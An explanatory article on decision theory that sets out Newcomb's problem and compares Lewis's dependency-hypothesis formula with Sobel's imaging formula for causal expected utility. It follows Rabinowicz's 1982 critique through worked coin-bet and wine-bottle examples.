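# Rabinowicz's 1982 comparison of Lewis's and Sobel's causal decision theories

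## Newcomb's problem and the two theories Rabinowicz compared

Causal decision theories are theories of rational choice on which an agent should judge an act by what would happen if she did it, and give it no credit for merely being a sign of something good. They differ in how they calculate an act's value. Rabinowicz (1982), in *Two Causal Decision Theories*, compared David Lewis's version with Jordan Howard Sobel's. Both grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes. They are formulated quite differently but give the same answer in a great many decisions.

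### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it. An agent has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the guess was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that she would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and the agent knows all of this.

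| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, and her choice can't change whether the money is in the opaque box. That is a strong argument for taking both. But about 99% of people who take one box leave with a million dollars, while about 99% of those who take both leave with a thousand, which looks like a strong argument for taking one.

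Nozick presented this as a conflict between the principle of dominance (choose the act that does better however things stand) and the principle of maximising expected utility. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, explains that later writers have more often treated it as a conflict between two ways of calculating expected utility, which differ in the probabilities they use.

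### News value

A *possible world* is a way things might be, specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The degree to which she believes a proposition is her *credence* in it, written P. She attaches a value to each world. Suppose for simplicity that she cares only about money and that each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last, so the value of a world is the number of dollars she gets in it.

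The *news value* of a proposition X, written V(X), is the average value of the worlds where X is true, weighted by her credence in each world conditional on X:

V(X) = Σ P(W | X) × V(W), summed over the worlds W.

V measures how welcome it would be to learn that X is true. For the two acts in Newcomb's problem it comes to:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

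*Evidential decision theory*, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work, is the view that a rational agent picks the act with the highest news value. Here that act is taking one box, by a huge margin. With these sums of money, taking one box would still have the higher news value for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Readers who find the boxes too fanciful can consider a medical case instead. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is then bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. But quitting for that reason would be odd, since it wouldn't remove the gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same structure in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the two prisoners think alike. Each prisoner's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate,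 but doesn't cause the other to do so.

### Causal expected utility

*Causal expected utility*, written U, is the expected value of an act, computed so that the act gets no credit for being good news. In Newcomb's problem this is easy to arrange. Let q be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Her choice has no influence on the contents, so the same q goes into the sum for both acts:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

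U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is.

The value of q depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If she is sure that she will take one box, q is 0.99, and the causal expected utilities are $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both. If she is sure that she will take both, q is 0.01, and the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. The news values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but the first is the figure for someone confident that the million is there and the second for someone confident that it is not. Causal expected utility compares the two acts while holding her opinion about the box fixed.

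None of this has persuaded everybody. One-boxers point out that people who reason their way to one box end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has chosen to reward an irrational choice, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price quotes Lewis, a two-boxer, calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Rabinowicz's comparison concerns how to compute U when the decision is less tidy than Newcomb's, a question that arises only for people who already accept causal decision theory. It does not try to settle the debate between one-boxers and two-boxers.

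### The first causal formula

The first general answer came in a letter. Robert Stalnaker had just come across Nozick's puzzle, and on 21 May 1972 he wrote to Lewis with a proposal, which appeared in print eight years later as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He kept the ordinary shape of an expected-utility sum and changed the weights. In place of the credence in an outcome conditional on the act, he used the credence in a *counterfactual*, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then O would result". Logicians write it A □→ O. With outcomes O detailed enough to settle what the agent cares about, the formula is:

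U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O), summed over the outcomes O.

Applying this to the boxes gives the earlier result that taking both is worth $1,000 more. "If I were to take one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I were to take both, I would get $1,001,000" are each true just when the opaque box is full, so each has weight q. This assumes that the counterfactuals are read with the past held fixed, as causal decision theorists read them. They set aside readings such as "if I were to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be empty", which reason backwards from the act to its causes and then forwards to the contents of the box.

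Stalnaker thought conditional credences were useful for setting betting odds. He wrote that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will find the opaque one empty, and that her conditional credence gives the right odds for that bet. But it gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since a different choice would have changed the odds without changing the facts. He said "only an ostrich" would treat a mere sign as a reason for acting.

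He also saw that the formula could handle mixed cases. Suppose a man gives equal credence to two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer, one that a gene causes both and the other that smoking causes cancer. His conditional credence in cancer given smoking reflects the whole correlation. His credence that he would get cancer if he smoked exceeds his credence that he would get it if he did not, but only because he thinks smoking may be a cause, since the genetic explanation adds equally to both credences. So the formula counts against smoking only the part of the correlation that he takes to be causal, and he need not first find out which explanation is right.

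Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the idea out in detail in a discussion paper they circulated in January 1976. The published version, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978), gave philosophers the contrast between V and U that they have used ever since.

### A coin that nobody tosses

The formula has a weak point, and a coin toss is enough to find it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a terrible bet: the agent pays $100 for a ticket that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If she takes the bet she loses $99 on heads and $100 on tails. Now ask which of these counterfactuals is true:

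- If she were to take the bet, she would lose $99.
- If she were to take the bet, she would lose $100.

Suppose that the toss is a genuine matter of chance and that it will take place only if she bets. Then it is hard to see what in the world could make either statement true. It seems wrong to insist that the coin *would* land heads when it might perfectly well land tails, and just as wrong to insist on tails. If both statements are false, and the agent knows it, her credence in each is zero. The sum becomes:

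U(take the bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0

Refusing the bet is also worth $0. The formula therefore values a certain loss of at least $99 the same as doing nothing, and by its standard a rational agent may take the bet. If the stakes are reversed, so that a $1 ticket returns $100 on heads, the formula again gives zero. It gives a bad bet and a good bet the same value because its weights, which should add up to one, add up to zero.

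A defender can reply that exactly one of the two counterfactuals is true, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent would then give each a credence of one half, and the bet would be worth −$99.50, as it should be. Gibbard and Harper made this kind of assumption to illustrate the main ideas of their theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and some philosophers still find it attractive.

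However, the assumption has to be stronger than the sentence "either she would lose $99 or she would lose $100". Gallow points out that, on one well-known treatment of indeterminate language, this sentence is true although neither half of it is. The formula takes its weights from each half separately, so it works only if there is a fact about how the coin would land. Lewis did not believe that there is always such a fact.

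There can be a fact about a coin's chances even if the coin stays in somebody's pocket. *Chance* is objective probability, such as a fair coin's one half. It does not depend on what anyone believes, so it can differ from credence. If a fair coin has landed but a hand still covers it, the chance of heads is either one or zero because the outcome is settled, while the credence of someone who hasn't looked is still one half.

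"If she were to take the bet, the chance of heads would be one half" can be true even if neither "If she were to take the bet, it would land heads" nor "If she were to take the bet, it would land tails" is true. Weighting the payoffs by that chance gives 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, without assuming a hidden fact about the outcome.

The agent's credences still matter, because she may be unsure what the chances are. Say she gives half her credence to the coin's being fair and half to its having a 0.9 chance of heads. Averaging the two chances gives heads a weight of 0.7, and the bet is worth −$99.30. Lewis and Sobel both rebuilt causal expected utility along these lines, using chances for what is objectively undetermined and credences for what the agent doesn't know. Lewis put the chances inside hypotheses about what depends on the act, while Sobel assigned them directly to what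 might happen if the agent performed it.

### Sobel, Lewis and Rabinowicz

Sobel developed his theory before Lewis did, but Lewis published first. Sobel's manuscript *Probability, Chance and Choice* was a 1978 working paper, revised in September 1979. It was still unpublished when Sobel (1985) cited it alongside Rabinowicz's paper in *Circumstances and dominance in a causal decision theory*. Lewis had read the manuscript and discussed it when he presented his own theory in *Causal decision theory* (1981), published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

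Lewis's article was partly an attempt to reconcile the different versions of causal decision theory. He compared his own with those of several other authors and suggested that they had "more in common than meets the eye". Brad Armendt counted four versions (those of Gibbard and Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel) and found them much alike in spirit, but he thought their differences were philosophically significant.

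Rabinowicz's paper followed within a year. It appeared on pages 299 to 321 of *Philosophical Essays Dedicated to Lennart Åqvist*, which Tom Pauli edited for Åqvist's fiftieth birthday and the philosophers at Uppsala published. Rabinowicz and Lewis also exchanged letters in 1982, and Price (2009) printed some of them as an appendix to *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe*. The paper is hard to obtain, and readers now know its content mainly from Lewis's published reply, from Rabinowicz's later work, such as *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), and from Listwa's *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018). Lewis had believed that Sobel's theory was equivalent to his own. According to Listwa, Rabinowicz showed that Lewis's theory applies to fewer decisions than a version of Sobel's does.

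Newcomb's problem doesn't reveal this difference, because Lewis and Sobel both take two boxes. Price quotes Lewis's view that one should take the thousand however reliable the prediction is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel argued in 1994 that one should do so even if the prediction is certain to be right. Like the coin under the hand, the contents of the opaque box are no longer a matter of chance, and the agent just doesn't know what they are. Both theories represent her ignorance with the same fixed credence, so both give taking two boxes the same $1,000 advantage. The theories can differ only in a decision where something is still a matter of chance when the agent chooses.

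## How Lewis and Sobel calculate the value of an act, and when they agree

### Lewis's formula

Lewis begins with the agent's opinions about what her acts can influence. A *dependency hypothesis*, written K, is a proposition that fully specifies how the things she cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis gives the example of a cat called Bruce. The agent can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one hypothesis, brushing would produce loud purring, stroking soft purring, and leaving him alone none, so the agent fully controls the purring. On another, Bruce wouldn't purr whatever she did. Each of the three acts can go with any of the three results, which makes 27 such hypotheses. Exactly one is true, and the agent divides her credence among them.

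The causal expected utility of an act A is then:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

V(A & K) is the news value of doing A where K is true. So Lewis still uses news value, but only after holding fixed how things depend on the act.

The weight P(K) is the agent's unconditional credence in K, not her credence in K conditional on A. The formula differs from evidential decision theory only in this weight, because the news value of any act satisfies V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A & K). The agent's act may be evidence about which K is true, but it can't affect which K is true. Lewis calls dependency hypotheses act-independent "in a causal sense, though not necessarily in the probabilistic sense". If the weights changed with the act, an act would be valued more highly for being evidence of a favourable K.

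A numerical version of the smoking-gene case shows how much the choice of weights matters. Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) describes a smoker who values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 units and cancer at −1,000. Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.74 conditional on smoking this cigarette and 0.26 conditional on refraining. The news values are therefore about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, which strongly favor refraining.

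For Lewis's formula, suppose that she considers two dependency hypotheses, that she will get cancer whichever she does and that she will escape it whichever she does. Armendt's figures then give these values for V(A & K):

| | Cancer either way | No cancer either way |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −998.1 | 1.9 |
| Refrain | −999.9 | 0.1 |

Smoking is better by 1.8 in both columns, so it is better by 1.8 overall, whatever credence she gives to each hypothesis, provided she uses the same credences for both acts. With the conditional weights, 0.74 and 0.26 for smoking and the reverse for refraining, the values are again −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining.

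Lewis's formula, like Stalnaker's, still counts an act's real influence. Suppose the smoker also gives some credence to a third hypothesis, that she will get cancer if she smokes and avoid it if she refrains. Under that hypothesis, smoking is worth −998.1 and refraining is worth 0.1. A credence of only 0.002 in it is enough to make refraining the better act.

Bruce's purring and the smoker's cancer both follow with certainty once K and the act are fixed. When the outcome depends on a coin toss, K can fix only chances. Lewis therefore took a dependency hypothesis to be a set of counterfactuals, one for each act, about what the chances of the outcomes would be if the agent performed that act. Gallow points out that Lewis held this view of dependency hypotheses "much more tentatively" than the formula.

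### Sobel's formula

Sobel begins with single worlds. For each world W and act A there is an *image* of W on A, written W_A. It is a list of probabilities, adding up to one, for the worlds that might result if the agent did A at W. She does A in every world that has a positive probability on the list. If V(X) is the value of world X, the formula is:

U(A) = Σ P(W) × [Σ W_A(X) × V(X)], where the inner sum is over worlds X and the outer sum is over worlds W.

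In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz describes the calculation's two steps in words. The inner sum gives the utility of act A at one world by averaging the values of A's possible results, weighted by their chances at that world. The outer sum averages those utilities over all the worlds that might be actual, weighted by the agent's credence in each.

Sobel read W_A(C) = x, for a proposition C, as a kind of conditional: if A were true, C *might* be true, "might with a chance of x". When x is one, this means that C would be true if A were, and when x is zero, that C would be false.

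Reordering the sums shows how the formula differs from one that uses conditional credence. Let P_A(X) be the sum of P(W) × W_A(X) over all worlds W. Then U(A) = Σ P_A(X) × V(X). The agent gets P_A from P by *imaging*, which means moving her credence in each world to the worlds that might result from A there. To get P(X | A), she instead discards every world where she does not do A and scales up her credence in the rest proportionally. In Newcomb's problem, imaging on taking one box moves her credence in a world where she takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty to a world where she takes only the opaque box and it is still empty. Imaging on either act therefore does not change her credence that the opaque box is full.

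For cases without chance, Sobel often used a simpler formula built on a special "causal" conditional. This conditional, "if A, then B", is true if B is already true and would remain true if A were true, or if B is false but would come true *as a causal consequence* of A. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that this is stricter than an ordinary counterfactual, because much of what would be true if the agent acted would not be a consequence of her act. If the stricter conditional sometimes fails where the ordinary one holds, the weights can add up to less than one, which moves the act's value towards zero. A could then be worth less than 1 to an agent who cares only about doing A and values every world where she does it at 1. Schwarz suspects that Sobel did not notice he had strengthened the conditional. The objection does not apply to the formula with images, whose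 weights add up to one by definition.

### Two ways of putting chance into a conditional

Two statements about a coin show how Lewis's conditionals differ from Sobel's:

- If she were to bet, the chance of heads would be one half.
- If she were to bet, it might, with a chance of one half, land heads.

Lewis uses ordinary counterfactuals about chance, such as "the chance of heads would be one half". Sobel uses a conditional about heads itself, with a number that measures how strongly the act would tend towards heads. The distinction hardly matters when the coin's chance of heads is known, since both lead the agent to weight heads by one half.

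It matters more when no definite chance would exist. James Joyce, who adopted the same formula as Sobel in 1999, asks what the chances are that another child, one you never have, would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks there is no answer, because the actual facts don't make any assignment of chances reasonable. If he is right, every statement of the form "if you had another child, the chance of her becoming a dentist would be x" is false, so no dependency hypothesis built from such statements can be true. The formula with images still needs a weight for the outcome, but that weight doesn't have to be a chance that would exist.

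Joyce left the weight partly open. Gallow reports that Joyce required only that P_A(C) lie between two limits. The lower limit is the agent's expectation of the chance that C would have, and the upper limit is one minus her expectation of the chance that C's negation would have. Cases with no definite chance add nothing to either expectation. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that C would have a chance of one half, and credence 0.4 that it would have no definite chance. P_A(C) must then lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

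Lewis saw the difficulty and wrote that his approach and Sobel's would differ if he ever had to give up the assumption of definite chances, but added "let us cross that bridge if we come to it". Joyce thought that causal decision theorists should deal with cases where chances are not definite, and that they should adopt Sobel's approach when they do. In the bets below, the chances are definite and the images are those chances.

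### Translating images into dependency hypotheses

Comparing the formulas requires expressing them in the same terms, and Lewis had already proposed a translation. He divided the worlds into non-overlapping groups, with two worlds in the same group exactly when they have the same image on every act open to the agent. Lewis called the groups *tendency propositions*, because Sobel spoke of images as the tendencies of worlds, and suggested that they were the same as his own dependency hypotheses.

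In the 1986 postscript to his article, Lewis reports that Rabinowicz found a mistake here. Lewis's dependency hypotheses cover only how the things an agent cares about depend on her acts, while images cover how everything depends on them. Suppose two worlds agree about how her winnings depend on her bet, but differ over whether tossing the coin would startle a pigeon. If she cares only about money, the same dependency hypothesis holds at both worlds, but their images differ, so they belong to different groups. Lewis accepted the correction and distinguished "practical" dependency hypotheses, which cover how the things the agent cares about depend on her acts, from "full" ones, which cover how everything does. If the groups correspond to any hypotheses, they correspond to the full ones.

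He added that the mistake did no harm, because he could have used full hypotheses throughout. Both calculations give the same value as long as the agent's credences follow the chances. For example, a practical hypothesis K can be split into K1, on which the toss would startle the pigeon, and K2, on which it would not. The chances of winning are the same under both, so V(A & K1), V(A & K2) and V(A & K) are all equal. The credences in K1 and K2 add up to the credence in K, so the split leaves U(A) unchanged. Gallow proves a similar result for any two ways of dividing the worlds, one finer than the other, if each division together with the act fixes all the chances and the agent's credences match those chances.

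### When the formulas agree

From here on, let K be a group of worlds with the same images. Since every world in K has the same image on A, one can write K_A for that shared image and add up the credences of the worlds in each group. Sobel's formula becomes:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ K_A(X) × V(X)]

Writing out V(A & K) as an average over worlds turns Lewis's formula into:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(X | A & K) × V(X)]

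In both, the inner sum is over worlds X and the outer sum over groups K. The only difference is that Sobel weights the value of X by its image probability, while Lewis weights it by a conditional credence. The two formulas are bound to agree if, for every K with positive credence, every act A and every world X:

P(X | A & K) = K_A(X)

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, shifting weight between two equally good worlds doesn't change the sum.

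The equation combines three requirements:

- A & K has positive credence. Otherwise P(X | A & K) involves dividing by zero, and V(A & K) has no value.
- The images of worlds in K stay inside K. The conditional credence P(X | A & K) is zero for any world X outside K, so the image probability of X must be zero as well.
- Within A & K, the agent's credences match the chances.

We have ordinary reasons to expect all of them to hold. An agent who is still deliberating can usually give some credence to doing each act under each hypothesis. If she did A, the facts about what depends on her acts would normally remain the same, so the images of worlds in K should also be in K. In Sobel's terms, this also explains why Lewis leaves P(K) unconditional. When images stay inside their groups, imaging on A moves credence only within each group, so P_A(K) = P(K).

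The match between credences and chances comes from Lewis's *Principal Principle*, the rule that someone who knows the chance of an outcome should have the same credence in it, unless they have "inadmissible" evidence. Such evidence bears on the outcome without bearing on its chance, such as advance news of how a coin will land. If an agent has no inadmissible evidence and knows that A & K gives heads a chance of one half, their credence in heads conditional on A & K should be one half.

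Gallow derives the agreement from a single assumption that covers all of this, namely that P(X | A & K) equals the chance of X for every proposition X. For convenience he counts any number divided by zero as zero, but A & K must still have positive credence. Otherwise every credence conditional on A & K would be zero, and these credences couldn't match chances that add up to one.

### A bet on a coin

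An invented example puts the formulas to work. An agent can pay $1 for a bet that returns $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The toss will happen only if she bets. She is undecided, and for her purposes there are three worlds:

| World | Credence | Value | Image on betting | Image on not betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0.5 | $0 | half heads, half tails | no bet |
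| Bet, heads | 0.25 | $2 | half heads, half tails | no bet |
| Bet, tails | 0.25 | −$1 | half heads, half tails | no bet |

The table leaves out *centring*, the condition that if the agent does A at W, the image of W on A gives W probability one. Without centring, the image on betting is the same even at the world where she bets and wins, because it is based on the coin's chances when she chooses, and at that time heads and tails are equally likely.

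All three worlds have the same images, so there is a single K, with credence one. Conditional on her betting, heads and tails each have credence 0.25 / 0.5, or one half. Lewis's formula gives:

U(bet) = 1 × [0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × (−$1)] = $0.50

In Sobel's calculation, betting has a utility of $0.50 at each world, and averaging gives:

U(bet) = 0.5 × $0.50 + 0.25 × $0.50 + 0.25 × $0.50 = $0.50

Not betting is worth $0 on both formulas, so both recommend the bet. The formulas agree here because each act has positive credence together with K, K contains every world, so imaging cannot move credence outside it, and the conditional credences match the coin's chances.

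With only one K, it makes no difference whether we use P(K) or P(K | A). Suppose instead that a friend has already chosen one of two coins, the fair one or a bad one with a 0.1 chance of heads. The friend is good at predicting whether the agent will bet, and tends to pick the fair coin when he expects her to. The agent's credence that the coin is fair is 0.5 overall, 0.8 conditional on betting, and 0.2 conditional on not betting. Betting is still worth $0.50 with the fair coin, but with the bad coin it is worth 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70.

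There are now two dependency hypotheses, one for each coin. Lewis's formula gives 0.5 × $0.50 + 0.5 × (−$0.70) = −$0.10. Sobel's gives the same value, because the image on betting is a toss of the bad coin at every world where the friend picked that coin, even if she doesn't bet there. Imaging on betting therefore gives heads a total weight of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, and 0.3 × $2 + 0.7 × (−$1) = −$0.10. The news value of betting is 0.8 × $0.50 + 0.2 × (−$0.70) = $0.26, so an evidential decision theorist would bet. Lewis and Sobel would both decline, because her betting is a sign that the coin is fair but has no effect on which coin it is.

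### How later surveys place the two theories

The most detailed later comparison orders causal decision theories by how much they assume is settled about what would happen. On Gallow's account, Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume a definite fact about which outcome each act would have. Lewis and Brian Skyrms, who proposed a similar theory, assume only a definite fact about the chances. Sobel and Joyce allow that even the chances might be indefinite. Each group's formula generalises the ones before it.

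Gallow also proves conditions under which the more general formulas reduce to the simpler ones. If every chance that would result from an act is one or zero, each K determines a single outcome for that act. The agent's total credence in the hypotheses that determine O is then her credence that O would result, so Lewis's formula reduces to Stalnaker's. To show that Sobel's formula gives the same values as Lewis's, Gallow assumes that the chances are definite, that images are those chances, and that the agent has no inadmissible evidence.

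Other surveys treat the differences more briefly. Armendt refers readers to Lewis's 1981 article for a comparison of the four versions he counted. He says Lewis's theory, once filled in, is formally equivalent to Skyrms's, the version Armendt prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the various versions make equivalent recommendations "when cases meet their background assumptions". For cases that don't, it refers readers to a 2016 paper by Adam Bales.

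In a 1986 article that Gallow quotes, Sobel wrote that the differences between the two kinds of conditional, and between Lewis's theory and his own, were not great. He had cited Rabinowicz's comparison the year before. Neither the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry nor Gallow's article lists Rabinowicz's paper in its bibliography.

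## Decisions for which Lewis's formula gives no value

Lewis's formula gives an act A no value if the agent takes seriously some hypothesis K that is true at no world where she does A. V(A & K) is an average over the worlds where A and K are both true, and in this case there are none. Sobel's formula can't fail in this way, because every world has an image on every act, including acts the agent doesn't do there.

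Listwa reports in *The Faulty Signal Problem* that Rabinowicz used a counterexample to argue that Lewis's theory has a narrower scope than a version of Sobel's. If that version covers even one decision that Lewis's theory does not, the two are not equivalent.

Two invented examples show how an act can lose its value. One involves chance and the other does not.

### The coin bet with centring

Suppose that the agent bets on the coin and wins. It is natural to say that she would have won if she had bet, because she did bet and win. Centring gives this result, since it requires that a world where she bets be its own image on betting.

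For the earlier bet, which costs $1 and returns $3 on heads, the images are now:

| World | Credence | Value | Image on betting | Image on not betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0.5 | $0 | half heads, half tails | no bet |
| Bet, heads | 0.25 | $2 | heads | no bet |
| Bet, tails | 0.25 | −$1 | tails | no bet |

Sobel's formula still works. Betting has a utility of $0.50 at the no-bet world, $2 at the heads world and −$1 at the tails world, so:

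U(bet) = 0.5 × $0.50 + 0.25 × $2 + 0.25 × (−$1) = $0.50

This is the same value as without centring. Not betting is still worth $0.

Lewis's formula gives neither option a value if its hypotheses are groups of worlds with the same images. No two rows of the table now match, so each world is a group by itself. The group that contains only the no-bet world has credence 0.5, but she doesn't bet in that world, so V(bet & K) has no value for that group, and U(bet) therefore has no value either. The formula also gives no value for not betting, because the heads group and the tails group contain no world where she refrains.

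The trouble is not peculiar to this bet. Suppose that a group contains a world X where the agent does A. By centring, the image of X on A is X itself. Every world in the group shares that image, so the group can't contain a second world where she does A. Two things follow:

- For any group and any act, V(A & K) is either the value of a single world, which is also what Sobel's inner sum gives, or it has no value at all. So with centring, Lewis's formula never gives an act a different value from Sobel's. It gives the same value or none.
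- If an act's result would be a matter of chance at some world, that world's image on the act is spread over several worlds. Its group then contains no world where she does the act. So Lewis's formula gives no value to any chancy act that the agent is not already certain to perform.

The second consequence would rule out almost every practical decision, from taking a drug with uncertain effects to crossing a road.

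Patching the sum by counting a missing V(A & K) as zero makes the bet worth $0.25, half of what it should be. Worse, it makes an act's value depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do it. If we add $10 to every payoff and lower her credence that she will bet to 0.2, betting is worth 0.2 × $10.50 = $2.10 and not betting is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, although the bet is as favourable as before.

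Another patch drops the groups where the act is missing and scales up the rest. That gives the right answer of $0.50 here, but only by luck. When every group is a single world, dropping the groups without betting and rescaling is the same thing as taking credences conditional on betting. The patched formula is simply news value. Recall the friend who tends to pick the fair coin when he expects the agent to bet, and otherwise a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads. There the patched formula gives $0.26 and tells her to bet. Sobel's formula with centring gives:

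U(bet) = 0.1 × $0.50 + 0.4 × (−$0.70) + 0.5 × $0.26 = −$0.10

The terms cover, in order, the world where she doesn't bet and the coin is fair, the world where she doesn't bet and the coin is bad, and all the worlds where she bets. The total is the causal answer that both theories gave without centring.

### Chances at the time of choice

Rejecting centring for chancy outcomes gives Lewis a good reply to the coin example. His hypotheses concern chances, not images, and in Gallow's account these are the chances at the moment of choice. "If she were to bet, the chance of heads would be one half" is true at the no-bet world. It is also true at the heads and tails worlds, because the chance was one half when she chose, however the coin then landed. All three worlds therefore belong to one hypothesis, and Lewis's formula gives $0.50.

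Lewis can give this reply and still accept that when A and C are both true, "if A were true, C would be true" is also true. At the heads world, this rule makes "if she were to bet, the coin would land heads" true, but Lewis leaves such conditionals out of his dependency hypotheses.

So the coin example doesn't refute Lewis's formula, provided that the formula's dependency hypotheses concern chances at the time of choice. But it counts against Lewis's translation between the theories, which identified dependency hypotheses with groups of worlds with the same images. Anyone who accepts centred images, as Rabinowicz did in *Letters from Long Ago*, has to give up that translation. Rabinowicz's defence of centring in 2009 doesn't show whether his 1982 counterexample relied on it.

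### A case without chance

The reply is no help where chance plays no part. Suppose that a collector can open a bottle of wine tonight or keep it for ten years. Opening it is worth 6 to her. Keeping it is worth 10 if the cork is sound and 0 if the cork is faulty. She gives credence to three worlds:

| World | What happens | Credence | Value | If she opened it | If she kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
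| w1 | Keeps it, sound cork | 0.5 | 10 | w2 | w1 |
| w2 | Opens it, faulty cork | 0.25 | 6 | w2 | w3 |
| w3 | Keeps it, faulty cork | 0.25 | 0 | w2 | w3 |

Centring holds throughout and is unobjectionable here, because without chance it means only that if she does an act, what would happen if she did it is what actually happens.

Sobel's formula gives:

U(open) = 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 6

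U(keep) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 5

She should open the bottle. In Lewis's formula, w2 and w3 form one hypothesis, with credence 0.5, because they have the same images, and w1 forms another by itself. The formula gives keeping the bottle a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as Sobel's. It gives opening the bottle no value, because w1 is the only world in its hypothesis and she doesn't open the bottle there. The formula has nothing to compare with the 5, so it makes no recommendation.

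The trouble arises because switching acts and switching back doesn't return her to where she began. At w1, she keeps the bottle. If she opened it, w2 would result. But at w2, if she kept it, w3 would result, not w1. w1's hypothesis could contain a world where she opens the bottle only if that world shared w1's images, so keeping the bottle there would have to lead back to w1.

Hypotheses defined another way have the same problem. Gallow discusses the philosopher Brian Hedden's suggestion to use maximally specific ways for things to be that do not depend counterfactually on the choice. One way to make this precise is to take, for each world, the strongest proposition that would be true whatever the agent did. At w1 this is "w1 or w2", and at w2 and w3 it is "w2 or w3". These hypotheses overlap at w2, so the agent's credences in them, 0.75 and 0.5, add up to 1.25. Gallow calls it "a substantial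 assumption" that such propositions never overlap.

### Can Lewis dismiss the example?

The questionable entry is the one that takes w1 to w2. The cork is sound at w1, but according to the table it would have been faulty if she had opened the bottle tonight. Lewis might deny that such a pattern of counterfactuals is coherent.

This is hard to sustain as a point of logic. On Lewis's own account of counterfactuals, what would happen if A were true is, roughly, what happens at the most similar worlds where A is true. Suppose similarity is distance along a line, with w1 at 0, w2 at 3 and w3 at 4. The nearest world to w1 where she opens the bottle is w2, the only such world. The nearest world to w2 where she keeps it is w3, at distance 1, since w1 is at distance 3. This gives exactly the entries in the table, without contradiction.

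He would do better to say that the list of worlds is incomplete. Opening a bottle doesn't normally give it a bad cork, so there should be a fourth world, w4, where she opens the bottle and the cork is sound. Opening it at w1 would lead to w4, and keeping it at w4 would lead to w1. If she divides her 0.25 credence in opening equally between w2 and w4, the two hypotheses have credences of 0.625 and 0.375, and both formulas give:

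U(open) = 6

U(keep) = 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 0 = 6.25

The formulas agree again, but they now recommend keeping the bottle. Adding the world has changed the decision, because she now has some credence that she will open a bottle that would have kept well.

As her credence in w4 approaches zero, the value of keeping the bottle falls towards 5, and opening it eventually has the higher value under both formulas. When her credence in w4 reaches zero, Lewis's formula requires dividing by zero and gives no value. Some philosophers avoid this by treating conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Her credence in w4, conditional on opening the bottle under w1's hypothesis, can then be one even though her unconditional credence in w4 is zero, so opening the bottle again has a value of 6. But this works only if w4 is a possible world. In the original table, opening the bottle under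 w1's hypothesis is a contradiction, and no account of conditional credence yields sensible expectations given a contradiction.

Lewis could insist that a world like w4 must always exist. If opening the bottle would ruin the cork, then the hypothesis true at w1, being maximally specific, already includes that fact. There should then be a world where opening the bottle ruins the cork, but the cork would have been sound if she had kept the bottle. That world differs from w2, where the cork would have been faulty anyway, so the three-world table fails to distinguish two ways for the cork to be bad. This reply seems right for wine. It is right for every decision only if an act can never change the facts about what depends on it, as Lewis's framework assumes.

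### Dependency hypotheses without an analysis

Lewis could also take dependency hypotheses as primitive instead of defining them through images or counterfactuals. As Gallow notes, he accepted the definition in terms of counterfactuals about chance "not without misgivings", and giving it up would not change his formula. Brian Skyrms, who wanted to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals as far as possible, had already done without such a definition. His hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the results of her acts.

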